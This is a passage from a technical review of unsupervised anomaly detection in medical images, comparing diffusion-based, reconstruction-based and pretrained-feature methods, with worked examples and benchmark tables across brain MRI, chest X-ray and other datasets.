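With ordinary Gaussian noise, there may be no noise level that hides a lesion while preserving fine healthy detail. Suppose a lesion covers 400 pixels and is 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, and a fold of the brain one pixel across differs from its surroundings by the same amount. At ᾱ = 0.2, both differences shrink to 0.13, while the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.89, so a single pixel of the fold is lost in the noise. But averaging over the lesion's 400 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of 20, to 0.045, and the lesion still stands out by three standard deviations.

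Noise that varies slowly across the image doesn't average out in this way. AnoDDPM, proposed by Wyatt and colleagues in 2022, therefore uses simplex noise, a smooth random pattern at several scales. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the version with Gaussian noise reconstructed images, including their lesions, more faithfully than any other method. Switching to simplex noise raised the Dice score for tumours from 0.181 to 0.515.

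AutoDDPM, from Bercea, Neumayr and colleagues in 2023, is designed to change only the suspicious parts of a scan. It makes a first reconstruction and marks the pixels with the largest residuals. It then puts restored tissue in the marked regions, keeps the original scan elsewhere, and repeatedly adds and removes noise until the two blend. This preserves healthy anatomy outside the marked regions, but also any lesion that the first reconstruction fails to reveal.

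ANDi, the method of Frotscher and colleagues, skips the pseudo-healthy image altogether:

1. It adds noise to the scan at every step from 75 to 200.
2. At each step, it calculates what a slightly less noisy version of this scan should look like, which is possible because the original is known.
3. The network, which knows only healthy scans, predicts the same thing from the noisy version alone.
4. The squared difference between the two is the anomaly map for that step, and the geometric mean over all steps is the map for that type of scan.
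5. At each pixel, the final map takes the highest value among the patient's four types of MRI scan.

The geometric mean limits the influence of any one step. For example, errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.046. No step depends on the one before it, so the steps can run in parallel, whereas most diffusion methods have to remove noise one step at a time.

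Frotscher and colleagues train the network on "pyramidal" noise, a sum of Gaussian noise patterns generated at ten resolutions and enlarged to full size, but add plain Gaussian noise at test time. The network was trained to remove coarse blobs, which plain Gaussian noise lacks, so it tends to remove lesions instead. On validation scans with tumours, pyramidal noise raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.268 to 0.674. Filtering the anomaly map raised it to 0.853, and switching to Gaussian noise at test time raised it to 0.887.

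On the test scans, ANDi's best Dice score for tumours was 0.781, just above the denoising autoencoder's 0.763. The gap was larger for multiple sclerosis lesions on MSSEG, where ANDi scored 0.311 and the autoencoder 0.126, although thresholding the brightness of FLAIR scans did slightly better than ANDi.

Disyre, which Naval Marimont and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the gradual process of a diffusion model but replaces the noise with synthetic anomalies. It blends these into healthy scans at increasing strength and trains a network to remove them. The network then repairs a patient's scan in several small steps, and the accumulated changes form the anomaly map.

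### Protection against the wrong anomalies

Cai and colleagues tested most of these families on the same data. The table gives the AUROC and, for BraTS2021, the best possible Dice score. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the diffusion models have 132 million weights and the plain autoencoder has 2.35 million.

| Method | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | LAG | ISIC2018 | BraTS2021, Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
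| Plain autoencoder | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.790 | 0.745 | 0.392 |
| Memory | 0.696 | 0.569 | 0.826 | 0.795 | 0.691 | 0.308 |
| Inpainting | 0.680 | 0.561 | 0.853 | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.358 |
| Denoising, coarse noise | 0.861 | 0.686 | 0.832 | 0.716 | 0.700 | 0.711 |
| Synthetic anomalies, seamless | 0.819 | 0.657 | 0.835 | 0.596 | 0.719 | 0.182 |
| AnoDDPM, Gaussian noise | 0.523 | 0.412 | 0.399 | 0.412 | 0.731 | 0.181 |
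| AnoDDPM, simplex noise | 0.794 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 0.585 | 0.667 | 0.515 |
| AutoDDPM | 0.836 | 0.694 | 0.927 | 0.724 | 0.737 | 0.580 |

No method consistently beats the plain autoencoder. Denoising, synthetic anomalies and AutoDDPM perform much better on chest X-rays but worse at detecting glaucoma in retinal photographs (LAG).

This pattern fits a common objection, that a network trained to reject certain alterations is protected only against anomalies that resemble them. Glaucoma changes the shape of the optic nerve head, which looks nothing like a blob of noise or a pasted patch. The theory also supports the objection, because the guarantee that Yamaç and colleagues prove for push and pull covers only the neighbourhoods of the sampled perturbations, as they point out.

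The protection can extend beyond what the guarantee covers. Yamaç and colleagues damaged their training photographs with blur, sensor noise, resampling and JPEG compression. The network then detected rain with an average AUROC of 0.946 and underwater photographs with 0.967, although neither occurred in training. The plain autoencoder scored 0.440 and 0.295. This is good evidence that detection transfers between kinds of damage that affect a whole photograph. It doesn't show that the network would detect a small lesion in an otherwise perfect scan, and the experiments did not include medical images.

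Other methods widen the range of alterations, as pyramidal noise does with its ten resolutions. Baugh and colleagues proposed in 2023 to train on several kinds of synthetic anomaly and validate on others. This lets a developer check whether a network generalizes beyond the examples it trained on, though the held-out examples are still guesses at what disease looks like.

Normalised autoencoders are the most principled of these methods, because the model's own errors determine which images it learns to reconstruct poorly. But any low-error region that the sampler's short chains of steps never visit keeps its low error, and the space of images has far more room for such regions than a space of eight-number descriptions.

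### Checking that a model restores healthy anatomy

Cai and colleagues found only a weak relation between reconstruction quality and detection, so a high detection score doesn't show that the pseudo-healthy image is good. Their autoencoder with a perceptual loss produced visibly distorted images but was among the best detectors. Microscope images of lymph-node tissue were an exception. Tumour cells in these images differ from healthy ones in fine detail, and methods with faithful reconstructions did best (AutoDDPM scored 0.807 and the plain autoencoder 0.368).

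Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, proposed three measures of the restoration itself:

- The Restoration Quality Index (RQI) measures how closely the model reproduces healthy scans that it hasn't seen. It is 1 minus a scaled perceptual distance, averaged over those scans.
- The Anomaly to Healthy Index (AHI) measures how far restoration moves a set of diseased scans towards a healthy set. It uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images. If the FID to the healthy training scans is 100 for diseased scans, 70 after restoration and 40 for unseen healthy scans, the model has covered half the distance and the AHI is 0.5.
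- The Conservation and Correction Index (CACI) measures whether the model changes lesions and leaves healthy tissue alone. If S_H is the structural similarity between the scan and its restoration in healthy regions and S_A is the similarity inside lesions, it is the harmonic mean of S_H and S_H − S_A.

A network that copies everything has an RQI of 1, but its AHI and CACI are 0. A model with S_H = 0.9 and S_A = 0.5 has a CACI of 0.55. Computing the CACI requires outlined lesions, and the score increases with any change inside the outlines. Replacing a tumour with nonsense would lower S_A at least as much as replacing it with healthy tissue, so a high CACI means little without a good AHI.

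The researchers trained 14 methods on T1-weighted scans of healthy people and tested them on 171 annotated abnormalities of 13 kinds and on scans of 420 stroke patients. They counted an abnormality as detected if the model flagged at least a tenth of the pixels in its box. AutoDDPM detected 159 of the 171, PHANES, which also uses automatic masking, detected 157, and a plain autoencoder detected 25. Outlining strokes was much harder, and the best average Dice score, from PHANES, was only 0.218 even with the threshold chosen on the test set. The research group that developed the measures also developed AutoDDPM and PHANES.

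Across all 14 methods, those with better combined scores on the three measures also detected anomalies better. The CACI alone was a strong predictor of detection, but the RQI alone was not, because copying the input raises it. The relation is partly built in, because the CACI compares how much a model changes lesions with how much it changes healthy tissue, which is close to what a residual map shows.

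Among the five methods that restored worst, the relation reversed, and better restoration went with worse detection. This would be expected if those methods improved mainly by copying more of the input. A developer who starts with a blurry model and sharpens it may therefore see detection fall before it rises. Even among the five best, a higher AHI went with lower Dice scores on large strokes. Bercea and colleagues suggest this is because the stroke outlines include some healthy tissue, which a model that restores well leaves unchanged. These correlations are fragile because each group has only five methods.

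The researchers also asked 16 radiologists, 13 of them residents, to rate 180 images each: 30 real scans without disease and 30 restorations from each of five methods. They rated the images, shown in random order, for realness, quality and health on a scale from 1 to 5. Real scans scored only slightly higher for realness than restored ones, though the three experienced radiologists told them apart better than the residents did. The RQI correlated very strongly with the realness and quality ratings, and the AHI correlated somewhat less strongly with the health ratings. One method, RA, received health ratings close to those of real scans but had an AHI of only 0.16, against 0.49 for AutoDDPM. Bercea and colleagues explain that RA's restorations were too alike, which worsens the FID.

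The radiologists never saw a restoration beside the original scan, so they could judge whether a brain looked healthy but not whether it was still the same patient's. A model that returned a sharp image of another healthy person's brain would have done very well. For the same reason, the study could not test the CACI. Artificial lesions offer a partial check, because a developer who adds one to a healthy scan still has the original and can measure whether the model recovers that original.

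## Pretrained features and transfer from other images

The perceptual distance did well in several of the comparisons above, although its network was trained on ordinary photographs. Other detectors rely more heavily on such a network, looking for anomalies in its internal representations of each image, or features, instead of in the pixels. Usually the network has learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection of everyday images, and engineers freeze its weights before using it for detection.

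### Why features can separate what pixels cannot

Suppose healthy tissue has a striped texture. A row of four pixels is either (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), depending on where the stripes fall, while diseased tissue is a smooth (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The mean squared difference is 0.04 between the two healthy rows but 0.01 between the diseased row and either healthy one. An autoencoder whose code is too small to record the position of the stripes outputs the average of the healthy rows, which is the same as the diseased row. Its error is 0.01 on healthy tissue and 0 on diseased tissue.

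A single feature, the average absolute difference between neighbouring pixels, distinguishes the diseased row, where it is 0, from the two healthy rows, where it is 0.2. But this feature doesn't measure brightness, so it would miss a lesion that brightened the first row to (0.7, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9).

A pretrained network computes hundreds of features at each position. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes. Cai and colleagues suggest that anomalies lie further from normal images in this space, which makes them harder to reconstruct by accident.

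### Reconstructing features

Meissen and colleagues proposed the feature autoencoder (FAE) in 2022. It passes a scan through the early layers of a frozen network, compresses and rebuilds the resulting feature maps, and compares the rebuilt maps with the originals using SSIM.

Reverse distillation, from Deng and Li in the same year, condenses feature maps from several layers of a frozen "teacher" network into one compact code. A "student" decoder, trained only on normal images, learns to recreate the teacher's maps from that code. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two sets of maps. UniAD, which You and colleagues built to avoid the identical shortcut, reconstructs features with a transformer. When it rebuilds the features at one position, it masks that position and its neighbours so that it cannot copy the original features.

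Cai and colleagues tested the FAE with two error measures, which lets readers compare the effect of changing the space with the effect of changing the error measure. The table gives AUROCs and, for BraTS2021, the best possible Dice score.

| Compared quantity and error | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | LAG | BraTS2021, Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, squared error | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.790 | 0.392 |
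| Pixels, SSIM | 0.809 | 0.545 | 0.927 | 0.676 | 0.357 |
| Features, squared error | 0.742 | 0.531 | 0.830 | 0.737 | 0.448 |
| Features, SSIM | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.932 | 0.846 | 0.528 |

Moving from pixels to features lowered the AUROC on three of the four datasets with squared error, but raised it on all four with SSIM. Scale may be one reason. A feature map whose values are ten times larger contributes a hundred times as much to the squared error, whereas SSIM compares patterns within each map. The FAE's autoencoder also differs from the one used on pixels, so the table doesn't perfectly isolate the effects of the features and the loss. Still, the pretrained features alone are unlikely to explain the FAE's results.

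### Distance to normal features

A detector can also skip reconstruction and measure how far an image's features are from normal ones. PatchCore, which Roth and colleagues introduced in 2022 for industrial inspection, does this with a memory bank:

1. It extracts features at every position of every normal image.
2. It keeps a representative subset of them.
3. For a new image, it finds the nearest stored features to those at each position.

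The distances form the anomaly map, and the largest one largely determines the image's score.

Mahalanobis distance needs no memory bank. It summarises the normal features by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. An image with features f has the distance

d(f) = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)].

This measures the departure in each direction relative to the normal spread in that direction.

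The two pixels in the earlier example can represent two features. Scene brightness averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each pixel's variance is 0.0104, and their covariance is 0.01. The variance is 0.0204 along the diagonal, where both pixels brighten together, and 0.0004 perpendicular to it.

- The overexposed image (1, 1) differs from the mean only along the diagonal, by a squared distance of 0.5, so d = √(0.5/0.0204) = 5.0.
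- The slightly noisy image (0.48, 0.52) differs only across the diagonal, by 0.0008, so d = √(0.0008/0.0004) = 1.4.
- The anomaly (0.2, 0.8) also differs only across it, by 0.18, so d = √(0.18/0.0004) = 21.2.

The autoencoder gave the overexposed image no error at all, while Mahalanobis distance ranks it well above the noisy one.

However, a single mean works badly when the normal images form separate groups. If a feature is close to 1 in one group and close to 5 in another equally large group, its mean is 3, so an anomaly with a value of 3 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. PatchCore would measure a distance of about 2 to the nearest stored feature.

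Estimating the covariance matrix also requires many images. MVTec-AD has an average of 242 images per category, according to Lagogiannis and colleagues, while the last layer of ResNet18, a common small network, has 512 features. With 242 images, the training features have zero variance in at least 271 directions, so Σ has no inverse. The usual remedy, shrinkage, adds a little variance in every direction. A harmless new image may still get a high anomaly score if it departs from the mean in a direction that looked constant only because the sample was small.

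PaDiM, another industrial method, fits a separate mean and covariance matrix at every position. With 500 features at each of 56 by 56 positions, the covariance matrices alone hold about 780 million numbers. Lagogiannis and colleagues call its memory demands extreme.

### Results on seven medical datasets

Cai and colleagues compared several of these kinds of methods. The table gives AUROCs, with the mean over the seven datasets in the last column. Camelyon16 contains the microscope images of lymph nodes.

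| Method | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | LAG | ISIC2018 | Camelyon16 | BraTS2021 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.790 | 0.745 | 0.368 | 0.826 | 0.690 |
| Autoencoder, error divided by predicted variance | 0.865 | 0.769 | 0.944 | 0.808 | 0.701 | 0.606 | 0.830 | 0.789 |
| Autoencoder, perceptual distance* | 0.875 | 0.753 | 0.957 | 0.856 | 0.684 | 0.761 | 0.851 | 0.820 |
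| FAE with SSIM* | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.932 | 0.846 | 0.772 | 0.397 | 0.816 | 0.768 |
| Reverse distillation* | 0.747 | 0.578 | 0.939 | 0.675 | 0.683 | 0.595 | 0.748 | 0.709 |
| Self-supervised, AnatPaste | 0.884 | 0.710 | 0.951 | 0.718 | 0.807 | 0.566 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
| Frozen ResNet18* | 0.870 | 0.674 | 0.972 | 0.805 | 0.717 | 0.732 | 0.728 | 0.785 |

\* Uses ImageNet weights.

The frozen ResNet18 did surprisingly well, beating the plain autoencoder on five of the seven datasets. Cai and colleagues only fitted a Gaussian distribution to its features on normal images and ranked images by Mahalanobis distance. AnatPaste, which learns its features from synthetic anomalies, had a similar mean but did worse than the plain autoencoder on LAG and BraTS2021.

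The autoencoder that divides its error by the predicted variance gets similar results without using outside images, and its mean score is slightly higher than the frozen network's. The scores on Brain Tumor may be misleading, because the images with and without tumours come partly from different collections. A network that is sensitive to image style could separate them without detecting a tumour.

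Adapting the features to normal medical images helped little. PANDA, which fine-tunes the larger ResNet152, raised that network's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.884 on RSNA but lowered it from 0.730 to 0.702 on Camelyon16. Fine-tuning ResNet18 with a contrastive loss, which favors similar features for altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features for different images, lowered its AUROC on four of the seven datasets.

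Cai and colleagues conclude that industrial methods based on stored normal features or on teacher and student networks don't suit medical images. One of these methods, CFA, scored 0.651 on RSNA. The conclusion is broad given that they tested only two such methods, neither of which was PatchCore. Lagogiannis and colleagues had reported in 2023 that feature-based methods, mostly from industry, achieved the best results on several kinds of medical image and improved further with self-supervised pretraining. Their comparison did not include the perceptual or variance-based autoencoders, which may explain part of the disagreement.

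Researchers are still trying to detect anomalies by matching image features without training. *HiMatch-AD* (2026) does this for medical images with features from DINOv3, a large network pretrained without labels, and *Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI with 2D Foundation Models* (2026) extends the approach to whole brain scans. Such transfer can be uneven. In tests by Cai and colleagues, AnomalyCLIP, an earlier model that links images with text, reached an AUROC of 0.849 on BraTS2021 but only 0.518 on VinDr-CXR, without training on either dataset.

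### Small lesions on coarse maps

Pretrained networks shrink an image as they process it. The successive stages of a ResNet turn a 224 by 224 pixel image into maps of 56 by 56, 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 positions. Each position on the 14 by 14 map corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel square of the image.

Suppose a lesion covers 10 by 10 pixels and lies entirely within one such square. If the detector marks exactly that square, it marks 256 pixels, of which 100 are lesion, and the Dice score is 200/356, or 0.56. If the lesion straddles a corner where four squares meet and the detector marks all four, the score falls to 200/1,124, or 0.18, even though the detector has found the lesion in both cases.

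A small lesion can also disappear when the frozen ResNet18 averages its last feature map over all 49 positions, because a change at one position moves the average by only 1/49 as much. Cai and colleagues note that detectors often combine several layers as a compromise, but that any choice of layers favours lesions of a particular size.

The maps also look different. The perceptual autoencoder and the FAE tend to mark more than the tumour but produce few false points on healthy tissue. The denoising autoencoder and AutoDDPM outline small tumours better but produce more false points. Feature scores are well above zero even on healthy tissue, so Cai and colleagues expect clinicians to find them hard to read without calibration.

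### Anomalies as broken regularities

In *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021) tested MahaAD, a detector that sums Mahalanobis distances from several layers of a frozen ImageNet network, in 73 experiments. The seven medical experiments covered corrupted retinal scans and chest X-rays, diseased chest X-rays, and retinal photographs with four levels of disease severity. The table gives mean AUROCs for five groups of experiments.

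| Method | One CIFAR class as normal | Industrial defects | Medical | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Change of visual style | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, pixel likelihood | 0.538 | 0.820 | 0.558 | 0.088 | 0.345 | 0.470 |
| CFlow, feature likelihood | 0.750 | 0.957 | 0.688 | 0.066 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| DN2, nearest neighbours | 0.912 | 0.862 | 0.767 | 0.574 | 0.760 | 0.775 |
| MSCL, contrastive fine-tuning | 0.963 | 0.864 | 0.752 | 0.883 | 0.744 | 0.841 |
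| MahaAD, ResNet-101 | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.757 | 0.943 | 0.786 | 0.865 |
| MahaAD, EfficientNet-b4 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.768 | 0.962 | 0.838 | 0.893 |

Other methods did best on individual groups, but none did well as consistently as MahaAD. CFlow led on industrial defects but scored house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 photographs, so applying a likelihood model to features instead of pixels did not fix that failure. MahaAD took about 90 seconds to train on CIFAR-10, while one competitor took more than 12 hours.

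The CIFAR results probably overstate the performance of every method that uses ImageNet weights. A network trained on ImageNet's labels has already learned to tell animals from vehicles, which is much of what those experiments test. On medical images, MahaAD scored only about 0.76, no better than nearest neighbours with the same network.

Doorenbos and colleagues explain MahaAD's consistency through invariants, meaning properties that stay constant across the training set. They argue that the criterion should be whether a new image violates an invariant, not whether it is rare. For example, a Norwegian Lundehund is rare in a collection of dog photographs but isn't an anomaly, because it is still a dog.

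Formally, an invariant is a function g of the features that equals zero on every training image without being zero everywhere. Real data are noisy, so they look for functions g₁, g₂, … whose average squares eₖ on the training images are small, and score a new image by

s² = Σₖ gₖ(f)²/eₖ.

The less a property varied in training, the smaller its eₖ and the more heavily it counts. If each gₖ is linear, the solutions are the principal components, and s is exactly the Mahalanobis distance. In the two-feature example, the strong invariant is that both values are equal (e = 0.0004), and the weak one is that their average is 0.5 (e = 0.0204).

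To test the explanation, the researchers scored images with only some of the principal components. Performance levelled off at about 3% of the total variance when they started with the components that varied least, but only at more than 80% when they started with those that varied most.

The account also implies that a more varied training set has fewer invariants. When the researchers added more CIFAR-10 classes to the training set, MahaAD became worse at flagging images from a class left out but still detected handwritten digits and house numbers. They regard this as correct behaviour, but a hospital might disagree if it wanted to catch a tumour type absent from a varied training set.

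Some properties are constant in the training data only by accident. If every training scan comes from one scanner, that scanner's typical contrast is an invariant, and Mahalanobis distance will increase sharply for scans from a different scanner.

The formula also fits a Gaussian distribution to the features, which often aren't Gaussian when they come from a pretrained network. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) identifies the length of the feature vector as a strong source of error in detectors for image classifiers. It corrects this by dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). This helps only if the length carries no information about the anomaly.

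### Photographs or medical images for pretraining

Pretraining on medical images instead of ImageNet seems natural. Cai and colleagues call ImageNet weights suboptimal for medical use but did not test a medically pretrained network. *Anomaly Detection in Retinal Images using Multi-Scale Deep Feature Sparse Coding* (2022) compared the two and reports better detection with features learned from medical images.

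Most other evidence comes from classifiers trained with disease labels, and it is mixed. RadImageNet is a large collection of labelled radiology images. Its creators reported AUROC gains of up to 9.4% over ImageNet in 2022, according to *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025). But *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) found ImageNet better on most of seven medical tasks.

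In those tests the researchers trained the networks further on the new task, which can make up for poor starting features. A frozen network gets no further training. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* (2026) compared frozen networks on knee, breast and thyroid images. Only a ResNet50 pretrained on RadImageNet beat the ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet on all four datasets. BrainIAC, a model pretrained on brain scans, mostly did worse than the ImageNet network, so medical pretraining alone was not enough to beat it. RadImageNet's creators had used similar knee, breast and thyroid tasks, so these datasets may suit the RadImageNet network particularly well.

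Two networks can also be equally accurate on familiar images but rely on different cues. *Source Matters* (2024) trained classifiers on images with misleading shortcuts, such as a text tag. When the shortcut no longer indicated the right answer, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 with ImageNet pretraining and to 0.22 with RadImageNet. The paper suggests that ImageNet networks may respond to letters because letters help them recognise objects such as computer keyboards. An anomaly detector with the same sensitivity could raise a false alarm when an X-ray has a new style of label.

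### When the features omit the property that matters

If the network maps two different images to identical features, every score computed from those features is also identical, whether the method uses a memory bank or a covariance matrix.

Pretraining is meant to make a network's features insensitive to some differences between images. A photograph of a cat keeps its label when it is brightened or mirrored, so a good classifier learns to respond similarly to the original and the altered version. Preprocessing can have the same effect. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* points out that some networks rescale each image's brightness before computing features, which largely cancels a uniform change in intensity. This is useful if the scanner caused the change, but harmful if disease has darkened a whole organ that fills the image.

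A weakly recorded property is less of a problem for Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the normal spread. A feature that changes by only 0.01 can still produce a high anomaly score if it normally varies by 0.001. Nearest-neighbour distance has no such correction, so larger variations in other features would hide the change.

NFAD, the detector for engine blades described earlier, goes the other way and deliberately removes the directions associated with harmless changes. Cao and colleagues keep the 16 strongest directions for lighting and the 16 strongest for background, and combine them in a matrix V. If r is the difference between a patch's features and their reconstruction, NFAD replaces it with

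r′ = r − V Vᵀ r.

This removes a fraction ‖V Vᵀ r‖²/‖r‖² of the squared error. For r = (0.3, 0.4), with the first axis as the only harmless direction, the fraction is 0.09/0.25, or 36%.

The removed directions overlap with those of defects for more than one network and more than one way of measuring the error. With DINOv3 features and nearest-neighbour differences, they held 48% of the squared error on defective patches and 44% on normal ones. For an older convolutional network, both figures were 18.5%. By chance, they would hold 4% to 5%. On the blades, the direction from the average normal error to the average defective error lay 58% within the removed directions, so much of what distinguishes a defect looks like a change of lighting or background.

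The contrast between defective and normal patches can remain after the removal. If a defective patch has a squared error of 1.00 and a normal one 0.25, removing 42% of each leaves 0.58 and 0.145, and the ratio is still 4. On the blades, the ratio of error sizes changed by less than 5%. But a defect that lay entirely within the removed directions would vanish.

### Comparing brain regions with healthy templates

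Venkatesh, Madarkar and Mopuri (2026), in *BrainNorm*, argue that voxel residuals mix disease with scanner noise and alignment errors, and that a model of healthy anatomy need not redraw the brain at all. BrainNorm is a foundation model, a large pretrained network meant for many tasks. It compares features region by region:

1. It divides a T1-weighted scan into 218 anatomical regions and encodes each as a vector of length one.
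2. A language model encodes short texts that name a region and an age, from 10 to 100 years in steps of 0.1. A small network converts these roughly 200,000 text codes into templates.
3. Training on healthy scans pulls each region's vector towards templates for the same region at similar ages and away from those for other regions.
4. For a patient, the model compares each region with the healthy template for the patient's age. Low similarity suggests an abnormality there.

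In the third step, the target similarity for a template at age a is exp(−(age − a)²/2σ²) within a fixed age window and zero outside it. If σ were two years, a template two years from the person's age would have a target of 0.61. This makes the templates for each region change smoothly with age.

The model trained on 80% of 48,018 healthy scans from the UK Biobank. A simple linear classifier on its frozen features classified disease better than nine fully trained competing models, and the regions it flagged matched the known patterns of several neurodegenerative disorders. The UK Biobank recruited middle-aged and older adults, so the templates for children must depend almost entirely on the text.

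The features also changed between studies. The model matched a region's name to the right vector 91% of the time on UK Biobank scans but only 67% to 74% of the time on six other collections. Fine-tuning on local healthy scans raised accuracy on ADNI from 70% to 80%.

BrainNorm is better suited to diseases that shrink whole regions than to small lesions. Its smallest unit is a block of 512 voxels (8 × 8 × 8), while the average lesion in MSLUB covers 106 voxels. The model then pools many blocks into one vector per region.

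### Compact representations

Yamaç and colleagues predict that representing normal images more compactly can make anomalies harder to detect in a model's latent code. As training tightens each group of normal images, the groups become easier to tell apart, but the model also moves anomalies towards the nearest group.

Suppose the codes of two normal groups have centres at 0 and 10 and a radius of 2, and an anomaly's code is at 4. After further training, the centres are at 0 and 8, the radius is 1 and the anomaly is at 0.5. The distance between the groups has grown from 5 radii to 8, but the anomaly is now inside the first group. Reconstruction error may become better at detecting the anomaly, because the model now redraws it as a normal image, but a classifier that uses only the code can no longer distinguish it from the first group.

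They tested this on MNIST with four choices of normal digits, with and without masking and a sparsity penalty, for 16 configurations. In every configuration, the normal groups became relatively more separate with the push-and-pull loss, and all four measures of the anomalies' distance from them fell. With ordinary training, the groups became relatively more separate in only 7 of the 16 configurations, while the anomalies moved closer in 14. These geometric measurements don't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose.

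The same paper reports an apparent exception. Yamaç and colleagues pretrained a network on unlabelled heart recordings and added a second autoencoder to make its representation more compact. This improved a linear classifier's diagnosis of heart conditions on all five tasks, raising the AUROC on one from 0.892 to 0.928. However, the prediction is about anomalies absent from training. If the unlabelled recordings included the heart conditions, these would have been among the groups that training separated.

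Githinji, Gul and colleagues (2026), in *In-Batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in an Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task*, also found that anomaly detection from the code can improve without detection from the reconstruction error improving. They combined each brain scan's code with those of the most similar scans in its batch of 16. With six neighbours, a linear classifier's AUROC on the codes rose from 0.61 to 0.80, but the AUROC of the reconstruction error stayed at 0.84. The latter rose only with twelve neighbours, to 0.90. If a hospital used the method in the same way, a patient's score would depend partly on which other scans were in the batch.

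## Test results across scanners, people and lesion types

Most of the comparisons so far tested one disease at a time, often on scans from only a few machines. A hospital would use the same detector for many diseases, on patients of all ages and on whatever scanners it owned. The broadest test across diseases, ages and scanners is *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, a benchmark that Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers published in December 2025.

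### Eight detectors and four kinds of lesion

The researchers trained eight detectors on scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89. They trained one version of each on 2,976 T1-weighted scans and another on 2,972 T2-weighted scans, all from six scanners. The test set had 2,221 T1 and 1,262 T2 scans, some from healthy people and others from patients with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or white matter hyperintensities, which are small areas of damage common in old age.

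Four of the detectors (ANDi, Disyre, RIAD and IterMask) reconstruct the image. ANDi and Disyre were described earlier. RIAD fills in hidden patches, while IterMask hides a large area and gradually narrows it to the suspicious part. The other four (FAE, UniAD, reverse distillation and PatchCore) use features from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

The researchers chose each detector's threshold on about 92 separate scans that included all four kinds of lesion, then kept it fixed. The table gives the average Dice score per patient after median filtering. The stroke scans in this table came from scanners that were also used for the training scans.

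| Method | Compares | Tumour, T1 | Tumour, T2 | Stroke, T1 | Multiple sclerosis, T2 | White matter hyperintensities, T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIAD | Pixels | 0.161 | 0.236 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| IterMask | Pixels | 0.297 | 0.257 | 0.113 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| ANDi | Pixels | 0.232 | 0.425 | 0.281 | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| Disyre | Pixels | 0.264 | 0.645 | 0.432 | 0.172 | 0.109 |
| FAE | Features | 0.437 | 0.467 | 0.183 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
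| UniAD | Features | 0.239 | 0.381 | 0.178 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| Reverse distillation | Features | 0.231 | 0.283 | 0.117 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| PatchCore | Features | 0.321 | 0.372 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.049 |

Frotscher and colleagues reported an overall range of scores of about 0.03 to 0.65, although a few scores at the fixed thresholds were as low as 0.015. Disyre scored highest in four of the five columns, but FAE scored much higher than Disyre on T1 scans of tumours. All the detectors performed poorly on small lesions. If a detector marks as much tissue as the lesions occupy, a Dice score of 0.17 means that about five-sixths of the marked tissue is healthy.

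The researchers' conclusion that reconstruction methods located lesions best holds for Disyre and, to a lesser extent, ANDi, but RIAD and IterMask were often among the weakest. On T2 scans of tumours, the four reconstruction methods averaged 0.39 and the four feature methods 0.38. The difference is clearer for small lesions, where no feature method scored above 0.055. Coarse feature maps probably explain part of this.

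Disyre's lead may also come partly from changes made to its training images. Its developers stretch and mirror the healthy scans and change their brightness before adding synthetic anomalies. When Frotscher and colleagues left out these changes, Disyre did worse on the validation scans. They did not try the same changes with the other detectors, some of which might also have improved.

Frotscher had previously developed ANDi, which came second overall. To keep the comparison fair, the team invited the lead developers of the other methods to check its versions of their code. It also gave the older reconstruction methods the same modern network as the newer ones, so outdated architecture is unlikely to explain RIAD's low scores. However, RIAD's training was unstable throughout, so the method may not have reached its best performance.

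### Familiar and unfamiliar scanners

The stroke collection, ATLAS, includes images from scanners that appeared in training and from scanners that did not. Disyre's Dice score was 0.432 on the familiar scanners and 0.384 on the unfamiliar ones, and ANDi's scores were 0.281 and 0.209. UniAD scored 0.178 on both, and PatchCore scored 0.148 and 0.149.

These averages could differ because one group had larger strokes. The researchers therefore sorted the patients into quarters by total lesion volume and compared familiar with unfamiliar scanners within each quarter. The resulting groups had between 34 and 79 patients.

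In the quarter with the most damage, Disyre, ANDi and IterMask did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners. Disyre also did worse in the next quarter, and FAE did worse in the two middle quarters. UniAD, reverse distillation, PatchCore and RIAD showed no significant difference in any quarter. In a second analysis that considered lesion volume and scanner together, lesion volume affected all eight detectors, while the scanner significantly affected only ANDi and Disyre.

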